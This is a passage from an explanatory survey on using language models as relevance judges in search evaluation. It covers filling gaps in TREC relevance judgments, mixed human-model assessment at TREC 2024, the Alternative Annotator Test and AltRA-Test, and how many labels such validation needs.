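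When GPT-3.5 relabelled the whole pool instead of only filling the gaps, tau was between 0.80 and 0.93 depending on the measure, although its kappa with the assessors was only 0.27. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues therefore recommend relabelling everything if a new system has many unjudged results. When a Llama model filled the gaps, their size made little difference, which the researchers attribute to the model's closer agreement with the assessors. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and a less lenient model should cause fewer problems.

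Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin (2024) reached a much more favourable conclusion about the same model in *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation*. They removed 90% of the labels of 1 or higher from DL 2019, 2020 and 2021 and had GPT-3.5 replace them. Tau with the original ranking was 0.92 to 0.93, compared with 0.51 to 0.72 when they counted the missing passages as not relevant.

Their test was easier than filling real gaps in the labels, for two reasons. First, they removed labels at random, so the gaps affected all the runs, whereas real gaps are concentrated in new systems. Second, they removed no labels of 0, so GPT-3.5 never had to judge passages that the assessor had found irrelevant, where a lenient judge does the most harm.

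### The mixed procedures at TREC 2024

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* tested two procedures that combined UMBRELA with human assessors, and neither brought a clear gain. In one, people judged what remained after UMBRELA filtered the pool, and in the other, they edited grades UMBRELA suggested.

There are several possible reasons. UMBRELA's labels alone ranked the systems much as people's labels did, which left little room for improvement. Assessors cannot correct a wrong rejection by the filter, because they never see the document. When assessors edit suggested grades, they may accept some that they would not have chosen themselves. The experiment did not separate these explanations, and it covered too few topics to detect a small gain.

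Human editing may still be worthwhile for someone who needs accurate labels for single documents, even if it leaves the ranking of systems unchanged.

### Testing a judge against several people

Before using a judge, researchers can test whether it is about as good as another human assessor. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that requires at least three people and 50 to 100 randomly chosen items:

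1. The people and the model label the same items.
2. The researchers leave out one person and measure, for each item, how well that person and the model each agree with the others.
3. They calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both shares.
4. A statistical test checks whether the model's share is greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of model labels.
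5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for each person and adjust the results for having run several tests.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

For example, three assessors grade a passage 2, 2 and 1, and the model gives it a 2. If the researchers leave out the third assessor, the model agrees with both of the others, while the third assessor agrees with neither, so the model does better. If they leave out the first assessor, the model and that assessor each agree with one of the other two, so they tie.

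Suppose that over 100 passages the model does better than an assessor on 18, worse on 20 and equally well on 62. The model then does at least as well as the assessor on 80% of passages, and the assessor does at least as well as the model on 82%. With an allowance of 0.2, the model has to beat 62%, and it passes (*p* is about 0.002). With no allowance, it would fail. Passing therefore means that the model is not much worse than a person, and the allowance determines how much worse it may be.

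Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets of language and image tasks. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompt. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now old.

The test is hard to apply to search because it needs the same people to judge every item, and TREC usually has one assessor per topic. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer version, needs at least three human labels per item, but these can come from different people for different items. It repeatedly resamples the items, picks three human labels for each and replaces one with the model's label. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement.

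By default, the test allows the model to increase disagreement by up to 10%. If alpha among people is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by at most 0.04. The model passes if the fall is smaller than this limit in at least about 95% of the resamples. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha among people is below 0.2, because there is too little agreement for the model to match.

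The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%) with the default prompt, and in 95 (47%) when each model used its best prompt. The second figure may be somewhat high, since trying several prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck. The result depended mainly on the task, so a model that passes on one kind of search may well fail on another.

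### How many labels a test needs

Omar and colleagues found that models that passed with 300 items often passed with about 100 as well. With three people labeling each item, 100 items require 300 human labels. But researchers can learn little about rare errors from 100 random items. If 6% of the documents are relevant, the sample will contain about six relevant ones, far too few to estimate how many the judge misses. To estimate a miss rate of around 20% to within 10 points, researchers need about 60 relevant documents, which would take a random sample of about 1,000. They can use a smaller sample if they draw more heavily from groups likely to contain relevant documents, as in the Meta audit.

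A model can agree with human judges on most items and still miss most of the rare errors. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), models checked pairs of sentences from BLiMP, a grammar test in which about 5.5% of the pairs were faulty. The models agreed with the majority of human judges on 94% to 95% of the pairs, but a model that approved every pair would have done as well. The models found only 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, while a single human judge found 47%.

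The number of labels also matters less if the labels hide real disagreement. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers usually combine several people's ratings into one correct answer per item, even when the instructions allow more than one reasonable reading. For an ambiguous query, this practice counts a defensible label as an error.

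Neither the Alternative Annotator Test nor AltRA-Test accounts for which search system returned a document, so a judge could pass either test and still favour certain systems. Researchers can detect this bias by comparing the judge's error rates across types of system.
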